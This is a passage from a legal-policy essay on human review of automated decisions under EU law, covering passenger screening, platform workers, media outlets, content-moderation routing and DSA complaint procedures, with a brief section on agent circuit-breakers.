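The decision's treatment of temporary blocks may be its most important part for prior review. A blocked driver can't earn anything through the app, and the regulators counted this as a significant effect from the moment the block began, although a company can plausibly describe a temporary block as a precaution while somebody investigates. On that view, a human review the next day would not have made the automatic block lawful unless one of the exceptions applied.

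### The attempt to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a second omnibus, separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The new version would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which they are allowed. It would also have clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

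The second change matters more. If "necessary" means that the contract can't work without automation, few companies qualify for the exception. If companies can qualify even when their staff could make the decision, the exception covers most contract decisions, and applicants are left with the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. Businesses would gain some certainty, since the present text doesn't settle how necessary automation has to be, but largely by reducing human review before decisions take effect.

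The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, seemed unwilling to adopt the Commission's proposal as it stood. The Council's presidency circulated a first compromise in February 2026 (the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026)). The digital rights network EDRi, which had opposed the Commission's plan, found that the changes to the structure of Article 22 "appear to have been removed" (EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026)). A revised text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), followed on 21 May, and the Council must still agree any final version with Parliament.

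### Air passengers

Human review before a decision is already routine in air passenger screening. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passengers' booking data, known as passenger name records, to a special unit in each country. Software compares the data with police databases and criteria the authorities set in advance, to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals.

In 2022 the Court ruled on this system in a case brought by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation (C-817/19). Biltgen reports that five out of six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be wrong matches. According to the Commission's 2020 review of the directive, automated processing singled out 0.59% of passengers, and the units passed on the data of 0.11% after the human check. That is roughly one match in five, close to the one in six implied by the Court's figure.

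The Court did not strike the directive down, but it held that the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on human verification. It laid down how that verification has to work:

- Staff of the unit examine every match individually, by non-automated means, before they send anything to the police.
- Clear and precise rules guide them in this work, which must also exclude discriminatory results.
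- They keep records, so that others can check whether the processing was lawful.
- If the staff and the software disagree, the result of the human review prevails.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change their own criteria without human involvement. If nobody can find out why a program produced a match, the passenger may be unable to challenge it in court, and the official who has to review the match faces an equally serious obstacle. Two years earlier, in a case on the automated analysis of phone and internet metadata, the Court had also required a person to re-examine each positive result before the authorities take any measure against someone.

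The figure of five in six is good evidence that these reviewers do not simply approve every match. What the German court said of SCHUFA's scores does not apply to this software. But the figure is also evidence that the software filters very poorly, and reviewers may find it easier to stay alert when most matches are wrong than when nearly all of them are right. The figure also doesn't show how many of the accepted matches were correct, or how many dangerous passengers the staff let through.

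### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps, about 43 million in the EU by an estimate that Simet and Bacciarelli cite. Article 10(5) is the clearest rule of prior review in EU law. It requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for contracts or consent. A platform can still use software to detect possible fraud, but a person must decide whether to suspend the worker's account.

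The directive also lets workers ask for an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must name a contact person with the authority to discuss it. For a suspension, a refusal of payment and similar decisions, the platform must give workers written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

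At least every two years, platforms must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate how their systems' individual decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it. The staff who do this oversight need the training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. Reviewers who fear for their jobs are unlikely to contradict the system often, a problem the AI Act does not address.

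The directive combines prior review, review on complaint and system-wide monitoring. It reserves prior review for decisions that cost people their income and lets software make smaller ones, such as who gets the next delivery, subject to review and evaluation.

Most of this does not yet apply in practice. A directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law before workers can normally rely on it against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it (Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. Simet and Bacciarelli noted the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had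 not published a draft. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the implementation to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). In the meantime, a courier in Berlin has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which has exceptions and an unclear scope.

### Media outlets

The third example concerns content moderation itself. Since August 2025, Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 regulation, has given media outlets a chance to respond before a very large online platform takes down or hides their content. The rule applies to content that is already online, so it does not require anyone to approve articles before publication, which would be prior restraint of speech.

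An outlet first has to declare to the platform that it is a media service provider and that it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review. It must also be editorially independent of governments and political parties, and subject to regulation or recognised self-regulation. If the platform later wants to suspend the outlet's content or make it less visible for breaking the platform's own rules, it must send its reasons beforehand and give the outlet 24 hours to reply, though the period can be shorter in a crisis. The platform then decides whether to go ahead and tells the outlet.

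Article 18 has considerable exceptions. It does not apply when the platform acts against illegal content, protects minors or carries out its DSA duties to reduce systemic risks. Those risks include harm to public debate and elections, so a platform could try to justify many disputed removals under the last exception.

Article 18 gives the outlet time and a hearing, but it does not require a human decision. A platform could have a language model assess the editor's reply and delete the article a minute later. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to take the decision, but that person need not hear the driver first. The Amsterdam court faulted Uber on both human decision-making and hearing the driver, so its ruling is a fair guide to what each law is missing.

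In the football example, if a newspaper that has made the declaration quotes the same slur in its match report, the platform has to wait a day before removing the article for breaking its hate speech rules. The woman who heard the slur is an ordinary user, so she loses her post within seconds and gets the reasons afterwards.

### Why prior review is workable here

In all three areas, only a small share of what the software processes needs human approval first. The passenger system leaves about six people in every thousand for staff to check. The Platform Work Directive requires approval for suspensions and dismissals, which are a few of the many decisions an app makes about each worker, and Article 18 requires it for one kind of user. A law can make prior review practical by letting software narrow the field or by reserving human attention for the gravest decisions. Automated deletion on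 a large network leaves far more cases to review, even after filtering, and the staff needed would grow with them.

Requiring approval beforehand also works only if the decision can wait. Booking data arrive before the plane does, so the unit has some time to check a match. Delaying a decision about a news article by a day rarely does much harm, and the law makes exceptions for cases where it might. Suspending a driver can be more urgent. If a passenger reports an assault at two in the morning, the platform can't leave the driver on the road until the office opens. Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies, so the platform needs somebody on duty who can suspend the account at once. This costs money, but a large company should be able to afford it.

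The least obvious condition is that the reviewer should be able to get information the software didn't have. An official can compare a passenger's date of birth with that of the suspect who shares his name. A driver can explain that the odd route on Tuesday was a diversion, and an editor can point out that the footage comes from a court hearing. The staff in Kraków apparently had little beyond what the system showed them. A reviewer in that position can only repeat the system's result or replace it with a guess, and neither justifies much delay.

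On this last condition, moderation looks more promising than its volume suggests. A moderator has much more information than the filter if they can open the whole thread or read two lines from the author about what happened at the match, but no more if they see only the flagged sentence. No network could provide this kind of review for every deletion, but it could for permanent account closures, which are fewer. For someone who earns a living through the account, closure is also similar to a driver's dismissal.

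## The case for watching a system while it runs and being able to stop it

A platform that deletes a million posts a day can't have someone approve each deletion, but it can have supervisors watch the software. If deletions of one kind suddenly jump, they can find out why, switch off whatever is failing and restore the posts it took down. A supervisor who notices a faulty rule while it is running may help thousands of users, far more than a moderator who rejects a single wrong deletion.

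*TechDispatch #2/2025*, the EDPS's paper on human oversight of automated decisions, describes real-time oversight as the stage that "can be most consequential", because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Designers who set limits in advance have to guess what will go wrong, and auditors find harm only after it has happened.

The EDPS says this kind of oversight should be both "meaningful" and "effective". Meaningful oversight improves the system's decisions. Effective oversight has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm, promoting fairness or making decisions more reliable. Both definitions depend on results, so an organisation can't show that its oversight is meaningful by producing a job description. It would have to compare the system's decisions with and without the supervisor.

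The EDPS also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The supervisor must have the means to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. On a platform, for example, the last condition would exclude a supervisor whose bonus grows when the company reverses fewer deletions.

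The EDPS assumes a gap between a system's output and its effect, which is the weak point in its case. A hate speech filter that deletes a post within a second leaves no such gap. The EDPS recognises that a system can do harm before anyone intervenes, as when police arrest and search people whom software has picked out, then release them once a human has assessed the case. If there is no gap, real-time oversight mostly protects people affected by the system's later decisions.

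### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that someone outside the normal chain of decisions may protect people better than someone who has to sign every decision.

Baum and Laux call the person who has to sign a "gate", because the process produces no decision without her. They call the person outside the chain a "switch", because the system produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. Researchers have long ranked automated systems on a scale of increasing machine authority, on which a computer that waits for approval is one level below a computer that gives a human limited time to veto. In their view, moving from the first of these levels to the second changes what kind of role the human has.

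Baum and Laux argue that a person who must sign off on every decision protects nobody if she signs without judging. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. They read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring human approval before a decision takes effect, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a human who can monitor the system and stop it. They conclude that well-run monitoring may give stronger protection than the wording of Article 22 seems to require.

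This argument compares an effective power to stop a system with ineffective human review before a decision takes effect. Prior review can be more than a formality. Officials who check automated matches in air passengers' data before anyone acts on them reject about five in six. The Amsterdam court also refused to count the work of Uber's staff in Kraków as real human involvement, so Article 22 already requires more than a signature, at least in some courts. The argument is also conceptual and offers no experimental evidence on which arrangement catches more errors.

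Baum and Laux also see two difficulties with the switch. The supervisor has to stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part in each decision, and she may lose her independence over time. In their example, a clinician who has long worked with an early-warning system in intensive care starts to judge danger by the system's criteria, even when overriding it. A platform supervisor who has spent years looking at a filter's scores could easily adopt the filter's criteria too.

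The EDPS points to a technique from airport security for keeping human overseers vigilant. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. A platform could similarly mix known wrongful deletions into those a supervisor checks. AESIA's forced-error mode has a similar purpose, but it runs in a test environment, where the doctor may be more alert than during normal work.

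The strongest conclusion to draw from Baum and Laux is that no one should be the only check on a process they help to run. When the person who approves decisions is also the only plausible overseer, Baum and Laux recommend that a second person review patterns across many decisions and a third check compliance with the law. A benefits office could keep having its caseworker approve decisions before they take effect and give a supervisor in another department the power to halt refusals.

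### What a platform can watch and what it can stop

The simplest tool is a dashboard with alarms. It might show deletions per minute for each language and each rule, and how often moderators restore posts. Suppose deletions involving one slur normally run at 200 an hour and reach 3,000 after a match. The alarm alerts the supervisor to the change, but she has to read some of the posts to find out whether the cause is a wave of abuse or a wave of people condemning it.

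Spot checks therefore complement the dashboard. A moderator reads a sample of the latest deletions while the system keeps running. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and choosing samples that would reveal different effects on different groups. If the alarm goes off for one slur, the platform can start checking more deletions involving that slur within minutes, which a yearly audit can't do.

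Neither watching a system nor being able to stop it helps people whose posts have already been deleted. Baum and Laux count oversight as simultaneous with a decision only if the person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. A supervisor who watches completed deletions meets this condition only for future posts.

A platform can make time for human review by slowing the spread of a post instead of deleting it. The post stays on its author's page, but the platform stops recommending it until a moderator has read it. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, describes a related practice called reduction, which platforms use for posts they consider problematic but not bad enough to remove. With a two-hour hold on the evening of the match, the woman who quoted the slur would lose many readers, though fewer than if the platform deleted her post.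 If the post were real abuse, the hold would limit the harm while the moderator decided.

But slowing a post is also a restriction, so a platform that demotes a post for breaking its rules must generally send the author a statement of reasons. Enarsson notes that users often don't know that a platform has reduced their reach. If a platform holds a post without announcing it and never lifts the hold, it has in effect removed the post without telling the author.

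The most drastic measure is to switch something off. A supervisor could suspend automatic deletion for one slur or one language, or disable a feature that people are misusing, such as live streaming. The AI Act's stop function, which would not bind a moderation system, depends on the system being able to come to a halt "in a safe state". A driverless car can park, but a hate speech filter has no equivalent. Stopping the filter leaves abuse online, and disabling live streaming also cuts off footage from a protest. The supervisor therefore needs the power to stop small parts of the system, and some idea of what will happen when she does.

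### The Commission's crisis powers

Article 36 of the DSA also lets the Commission intervene from outside the platform in a crisis, if the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, recommends it (*Art. 36 DSA*, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The Commission can require very large online platforms to assess whether their services contribute significantly to a serious threat, and to find and apply proportionate measures against it. The platform chooses the measures, and the Commission can require them for no more than three months at first.

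A crisis, for this purpose, is an exceptional situation that could seriously endanger public security or public health across the EU or in a significant part of it. The recital, reproduced by Hannes Snellman, mentions armed conflict, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics. A platform might respond by changing its moderation or recommendation system. It could also use the measures Article 48 lists for voluntary crisis protocols, such as displaying official information prominently and naming a contact for crisis management (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*).

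Negotiators added the mechanism late, in closed talks on the final text. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 and other groups responded publicly with "serious concerns" and insisted that the mechanism must honour human rights. Their worry is understandable, because a government body that can press platforms to change what people see during a war has considerable power over public debate. The Board's role and the time limit reduce that danger, but they also make the mechanism slower.

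Article 36 is therefore a poor substitute for having someone on duty. It does not require anyone to watch a particular system or check a particular deletion, and a post can reach millions of people before the Board has met. The mechanism suits threats that last for weeks, such as a campaign of false medical advice during an epidemic.

### Terrorist content and the one-hour rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which covers terrorist content and has applied since June 2022, contains the closest thing in EU law to a duty of real-time oversight for moderation. It also contains the best-known deadline in the field, which requires platforms to remove certain content within one hour. The two rules belong to separate procedures, though people sometimes discuss them as if they applied to the same removals.

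The one-hour rule applies to removal orders. An authority in a member state examines a post, decides that it is terrorist content and sends the platform an order with reasons. The platform must remove the post or block access to it throughout the EU within an hour of receiving the order. The authority must normally explain the procedure to a platform at least twelve hours before sending its first order, and a platform that cannot comply for genuine technical reasons gets more time.

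In this procedure, the human judgement is made at the authority. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), examines how this works in practice through interviews with 62 officials, platform employees and outside experts. FRA points out that the regulation does not provide for the platform to review the post or contest the order before carrying it out. The authorities are seldom courts, and smaller companies are particularly likely to defer to them. The platform or the person who posted the content can challenge the order afterwards. Platforms that systematically miss the deadline risk severe penalties.

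The duty of human oversight applies to what platforms do on their own initiative once an authority has declared them "exposed to terrorist content". FRA explains that this can happen, for example, after two or more removal orders in twelve months. Such a platform must take specific measures to protect its service, but it chooses them itself, and the authority may not oblige it to use automated tools. If it does use technical measures, Article 5(3), which Enarsson quotes, requires effective safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to avoid removing material that isn't terrorist content. The authority also checks whether the platform has the capacity to do this.

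Suppose a news site posts footage of an attack to report on it. If an authority orders its removal, the platform has one hour to comply, and the duty of verification doesn't extend that deadline. If the platform's own filter finds the footage, the duty applies, but the regulation doesn't specify whether a person must review it before the filter acts, or how many cases a person must review. "Oversight" could mean a supervisor with a dashboard, while "verification" suggests that somebody checks individual items. A platform that slows the spread of a suspected video while a moderator watches it would satisfy both terms. A platform that deletes first and then checks a sample would have a weaker claim to have met the duty, especially when the footage is journalism.

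The same footage can be lawful on one account and terrorist content on another, because the regulation excludes material that people share for journalism, research, education or art, or to raise awareness of terrorism. Enarsson finds the regulation more explicit about human involvement than the DSA, which requires it only when a user complains. She also notes that no binding EU rule names types of content that a human must always review.

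FRA's interviews, which are not representative of the whole EU, suggest that the duty starts too late. The prospect of being declared exposed can lead a platform to remove lawful posts before Article 5(3) applies to it. FRA also finds that moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. A supervisor watching only total deletions would miss this pattern, because detecting it requires a dashboard that separates languages and someone to compare the error rates.

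Several interviewees also questioned the uniform deadline. They accepted that some content must be dealt with quickly, but doubted that everything the regulation covers is equally urgent. A live video of an attack can do its damage within an hour, whereas an extremist pamphlet that has been online for two years could presumably wait until a second person had read it. The obvious time to consider separate deadlines would be the Commission's evaluation of the regulation, scheduled for 2026.

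### Sending uncertain cases to people

Large platforms already let software decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to human reviewers. Enarsson reports that Meta tells users its AI sometimes sends content to a review team, which makes the final decision, and that the technology learns from the result. The software gives each post a score, and the platform sets the confidence level above which the software deletes a post without human review.

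To see what this can achieve, suppose the software proposes 1,000,000 removals. It carries out the 900,000 that have high confidence scores, and 2% of those are wrong. It sends the other 100,000 to people, and 20% of those would be wrong if carried out.

| Route | Proposed removals | Share wrong | Wrongful removals | Within reach of a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 900,000 | 2% | 18,000 | 0 |
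| Sent to a person | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3.8% | 38,000 | 20,000 |

Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, they can prevent only 20,000 of the 38,000 wrongful removals, or 53%. No one reviews the other 18,000. The automatic route looks ten times more accurate, but it handles so many posts that it produces nearly half the errors.

Routing still uses the reviewers' time much better than picking cases at random. If they checked 100,000 of the million proposals at random, they would see about 3,800 wrongful removals. With routing, they see more than five times as many for the same work.

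The platform could also send more cases to human reviewers, but each additional review would tend to bring less benefit. Suppose the next 100,000 least certain removals contain 6,000 errors. Adding them would double the reviewers' workload, from 100,000 cases to 200,000, but would raise the number of errors they could catch only from 20,000 to 26,000.

### When the machine chooses the cases

Dietrich raises a serious objection to this arrangement. At this volume, software has to sort the posts into hate speech, harmless speech and hard cases, so the choice of what humans see, which he regards as a crucial step, lacks human oversight. The software can't be expected to recognise hard cases better than it decides them, since both tasks depend on understanding context. If certain words mark a post as a clear case of hate speech, the software will delete irony and critical quotation without human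 review. Enarsson similarly argues that recognising when a case needs a human already takes some understanding of context.

If the software's uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, both routes would have the same error rate of 3.8%, and the reviewers would reach only 3,800 errors. In the example they reach 20,000, because the software can flag cases it is likely to get wrong even though it can't judge them reliably. Similarly, a person who is bad at judging Portuguese slang can still know that she is. A platform can measure how well a real filter flags its likely errors, so the objection doesn't defeat routing in general.

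Monitoring a system while it runs is much stronger against the remaining 18,000 errors, which the software made with high confidence and which are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose 10,000 of the automatic removals contain a slur inside quotation marks, and 6,000 of them are wrong. People who quote abuse to condemn it would then face an error rate of 60%, even though the rate for all automatic removals is only 2%. The football post could easily be one of these errors. Sending more doubtful cases to people wouldn't help its author, because the software didn't classify her post as doubtful.

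One reply is to add random checks of the automatic removals. If moderators read 5,000 of the 900,000, chosen at random, they should find about 100 errors, enough to estimate the error rate as roughly between 1.6% and 2.4%. About 56 of the 5,000 posts would have a slur in quotation marks, and about 33 of those would have been removed wrongly. An attentive reviewer should notice that a third of the errors come from this one small, easily described group. The software does not choose which removed posts are sampled, so the checks answer Dietrich's complaint about selection.

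The platform can then stop automatically deleting posts with quoted slurs and send all 10,000 to human reviewers. The reviewers now have 110,000 cases and can reach 26,000 errors. Lowering the confidence bar required reviewing 200,000 cases to reach the same number. The platform could also reopen its earlier deletions in this group, which would help people whose posts were not in the sample.

A stricter reply is to let the system delete on its own only in categories of content where people have tested it before launch and it has done well. It might be allowed to delete copies of videos that the platform has already banned, but not insults in a language with little test data. Everything else goes to a person or stays up. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory oversight, because people limit in advance what the system may do and can revise the limits as they learn how it behaves.

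Neither reply fully removes the objection, because the software still has to assign each post to a category. It can find quotation marks, but it will miss the author who writes "he called me a" and then the slur without them. The random checks also have to continue, because groups invent new codes and a category that passed in January may fail by June. The example leaves out missed violations. A threat that the software classifies as a joke with high confidence is not among the million, and moderators will find it only if someone reports it or if they also sample posts that stayed up.

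I think these replies justify routing, provided a platform uses them. Without random checks, a platform learns about its software's mistakes mainly from cases where the software had low confidence.

### AI agents

There is still little work on how Article 14 would apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Baum and Laux briefly suggest that agents may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to react in time, but that limits people set in advance could still work. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer terms for describing control over agents but do not interpret Article 14. They distinguish control over the data an agent can see from "action control", which governs what it may do at the moment it acts, and they list a "breaker" as one function of a control system.

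An AI agent in a benefits office might take hundreds of actions, such as closing files, stopping payments and sending letters, before a supervisor reads the first alarm. Requiring the agent to halt after it stops twenty payments in an hour, until a person has checked, would protect claimants better than a stop button alone. Article 14 lets providers build such oversight measures into the system, but the agent could still stop twenty people's payments by mistake before it halts.

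## The case for human review when an affected person complains

If an agent halts after stopping twenty people's payments, those payments remain stopped. Somebody has to reopen the cases, and the simplest way to find the wrong decisions is to let those people object.

The person who wrote a deleted post usually knows facts about its context that nobody at the platform knows. The author of the football post was in the stand when another spectator shouted the slur at her, and a short explanation from her can probably settle the matter.

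Complaints also help reviewers find the errors. In the earlier example, 38,000 of the million proposed removals were wrong. Suppose the software carries out all million removals, and one in ten authors complains about a wrong removal but only one in a hundred about a correct one.

| Removals | Number | Share of authors who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 38,000 | 10% | 3,800 |
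| Right | 962,000 | 1% | 9,620 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 13,420 |

About 28% of these complaints are justified. If moderators had checked 13,420 removals at random, they would have found about 510 errors instead of 3,800. Complaints can also reveal mistakes that the software made with high confidence and would never have sent to a person. Dietrich, who objects to software choosing the hard cases, points out that here the people whose posts were deleted choose them.

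The remedy also goes to the person who suffered the error. Because the platform deletes first and reviews later, it removes real abuse at once, but a user whose content was deleted by mistake stays silenced until someone reads her complaint.

### From the deletion notice to the court

The DSA, in the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, gives her several ways to object, all of which start from the statement of reasons under Article 17. The platform must send her this statement no later than the date it deletes the post. In it, the platform must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, and the law or platform rule it thinks her post broke, and explain why. It must also tell her whether software was used to detect the post or to help make the decision, and how she can challenge the result.

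The statement must be specific enough for her to use those remedies. A notice that mentions only "hate speech" doesn't tell her what to contest, but if it identifies the word that triggered the filter, she can answer that she was quoting someone. The platform does not have to provide a statement if it has no contact details for her, if the content is deceptive bulk advertising, or if an authority ordered the removal.

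Under Article 20 she then has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. If her complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse the deletion without undue delay. Either way, it must send her a reasoned decision. The article requires "timely" handling but sets no specific deadline.

People who report a post can use the same procedure if the platform leaves it up. If fans abuse a player online, the player can therefore complain about a violation the platform missed. A moderator who only checks proposed deletions would never see that violation.

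Article 21 lets her take the dispute to any independent body that a national regulator has certified, without first complaining to the platform. The body's members must have relevant expertise, and their pay must not depend on who wins. They normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement.

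She can also go to court at any stage. A court can bind the platform, but few people will sue over a post about a football match.

Enarsson observes that this design shifts part of the responsibility to users, who have to ask for human review. The platform mainly has to be transparent about what it did.

### How often complaints succeed

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms, other than small ones, to report at least once a year how many complaints they received, how long they typically took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. A reversal rate is hard to interpret on its own. If a platform reverses 2% of contested deletions, its filter may be very accurate, or nobody may be reading the complaints.

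The dispute bodies provide better evidence because someone outside the company looks at the post. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them within its remit. In its first ten months, up to August 2025, it received nearly 10,000 disputes, with just over 3,300 within its remit, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025).

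The body asks whether the platform followed its own rules, which it reads with reference to human rights. Where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform more often than not:

| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
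| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

It found against the platform in 35 of 77 cases about posts removed as hate speech, which is what happened to the football author. These figures show that a user who objects has a reasonable chance of being right. They are not error rates for moderation as a whole, because people tend to bring disputes they expect to win, and campaigning organisations supplied many of the cases about content left up.

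The bigger problem is that the body never saw the content in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions (72%). It decided these for the user by default because the platform hadn't sent the content. Account suspensions were the worst case. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find the content, or sent only the user's profile text. A default decision is of limited value to the user, since nobody independent has examined the case and the platform may ignore the result.

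Platforms often seem to do that. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech obtained more than 1,000 decisions on posts that platforms had left up, and Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. The Centre had reviewed 20 of them by the time of its report and found against Meta in every one, yet several of the comments were still online.

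Even users who win have to wait. Decisions took 65 days on average, which is far too long for a post about a current event, such as a sports match. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude, and it was restored in March 2026.

### Meta's missing text box

The case for complaints depends on users being able to explain the context, and until now Meta has given them little chance to do so. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*). The appeal forms had no place for an explanation or supporting evidence, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. The football author could have appealed, but she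 could not have told Meta that she was quoting someone.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users who appeal will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). People who report illegal content will reach the form in two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20.

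The settlement spares Meta a possible fine, but the Commission told the German news site netzpolitik.org that closing this part of the case was not a finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that a text box and an attachment will be enough for people who wrongly lost their accounts, because Meta apparently automates complaint handling too. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, wants Meta to explain who examines the new evidence and what part automation plays. She also wants the Commission to press for fixed deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

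Dimitratou's first demand matters most. If software reads the text box and rejects the appeal, the user has only explained her context to another automated filter. Whether the DSA allows this depends on one sentence in Article 20.

### Who has to decide a complaint

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and forbids them to rely on automation alone. This could mean that a person has to decide every complaint, or that software may decide most of them if qualified people supervise how it does so.

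The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend the second reading in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They stress the word "supervision", which leaves room for a more senior role than reading each complaint. They also rely on Recital 58, which calls for complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, "subject to human review" describes the systems, not each complaint.

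Their practical argument is that even the small fraction of moderation decisions that users contest would overload any realistic workforce. Moderators already work to quotas that leave no time for nuance, so giving them more cases would mostly produce more rubber-stamping. The DSA also contains almost nothing on these workers' pay, conditions or training, which would be a strange omission if lawmakers had meant the whole procedure to depend on them.

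Griffin and Stallman would prefer a smaller, better-trained and better-paid staff. Policy experts would examine representative samples of decisions, learn what triggers the software and feed corrections back into it. For example, if the software confused news reports about terrorism with terrorist propaganda, a reviewer would identify the features that distinguish them. Anyone about to lose access to a platform completely should still be able to appeal to a human and talk to them, with narrow exceptions such as spam accounts.

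This would probably make better use of the staff, but it has a serious weakness as a reading of Article 20(6). The sentence applies to "decisions", which the paragraph before it shows are the reasoned decisions that platforms send to complainants. Each of those must rest on something besides automation. If software rejects the football author's complaint and no person has seen it, it is hard to say that the decision was not solely automated, however well somebody supervises the software. The Amsterdam court took a similar view of Article 22 of the GDPR when it asked what Uber's staff had contributed to the decisions about the drivers.

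Their exception for closed accounts raises another difficulty, because Article 20(6) does not distinguish between a hidden comment and a terminated account. If supervising the system is enough to satisfy it for the comment, it is also enough for the account, and the human appeal they want for banned users needs another legal basis. The duty to handle complaints diligently might provide one, but it is much vaguer.

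The Recital 58 argument is better, though a recital can't override an article. The Court of Justice has yet to give clear guidance on this point, and Enarsson noted in 2025 that the same was true of the DSA generally.

The wording seems to favour the individual reading, which need not be as burdensome as Griffin and Stallman fear. Software could group complaints about the same video, put the author's explanation next to the deleted post and propose an answer, as long as a person with the time and authority to disagree makes the decision. A platform might also want software to grant obviously justified complaints without human review, since the post's author would be unlikely to object. Article 20(6) makes no exception for such complaints. There is some justification for this, because restoring a post can harm the person it attacks.

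### Copyright filters

Lawmakers wrote a clearer rule for copyright. Suppose the football author uploads a parody of the club's anthem, and a filter recognises the tune and blocks the upload. Article 17(9) of the 2019 Copyright Directive requires large content-sharing services to offer an effective and fast complaint procedure. Copyright owners who ask for a removal must justify their request, and decisions to block or remove uploads "shall be subject to human review". This wording applies human review to the decisions, whereas Recital 58 of the DSA applies it to the systems. Griffin and Stallman could fairly reply that lawmakers explicitly required review of individual decisions when they wanted it.

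The CJEU weighed this safeguard in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), decided in 2022. Poland asked the Court to annul the parts of Article 17 that make platforms liable unless they do their best to keep protected works off their services. It argued that platforms could comply only by filtering uploads in advance, which would restrict free expression. The Court agreed that large platforms would in practice need automatic filters and that this restricted users' freedom of expression, but it upheld the rules because the directive contains enough safeguards.

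A complaint procedure with human review was one of those safeguards, but the Court did not rely on it alone. It held that a filter which can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads is incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that platforms can't be required to block material if they would have to assess its legality independently to recognise it as unlawful. The complaint procedure is for lawful uploads that a platform blocks by mistake despite these limits.

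The judgment therefore supports requiring human review when someone complains, but gives little support for relying on that review alone. A platform whose filter regularly blocks parodies can't defend it by saying that users can appeal. The judgment concerned copyright, but the same reasoning would count against a hate speech filter that regularly deletes quotations, at least where a law in practice obliges the platform to use a filter.

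### NetzDG and the Oversight Board

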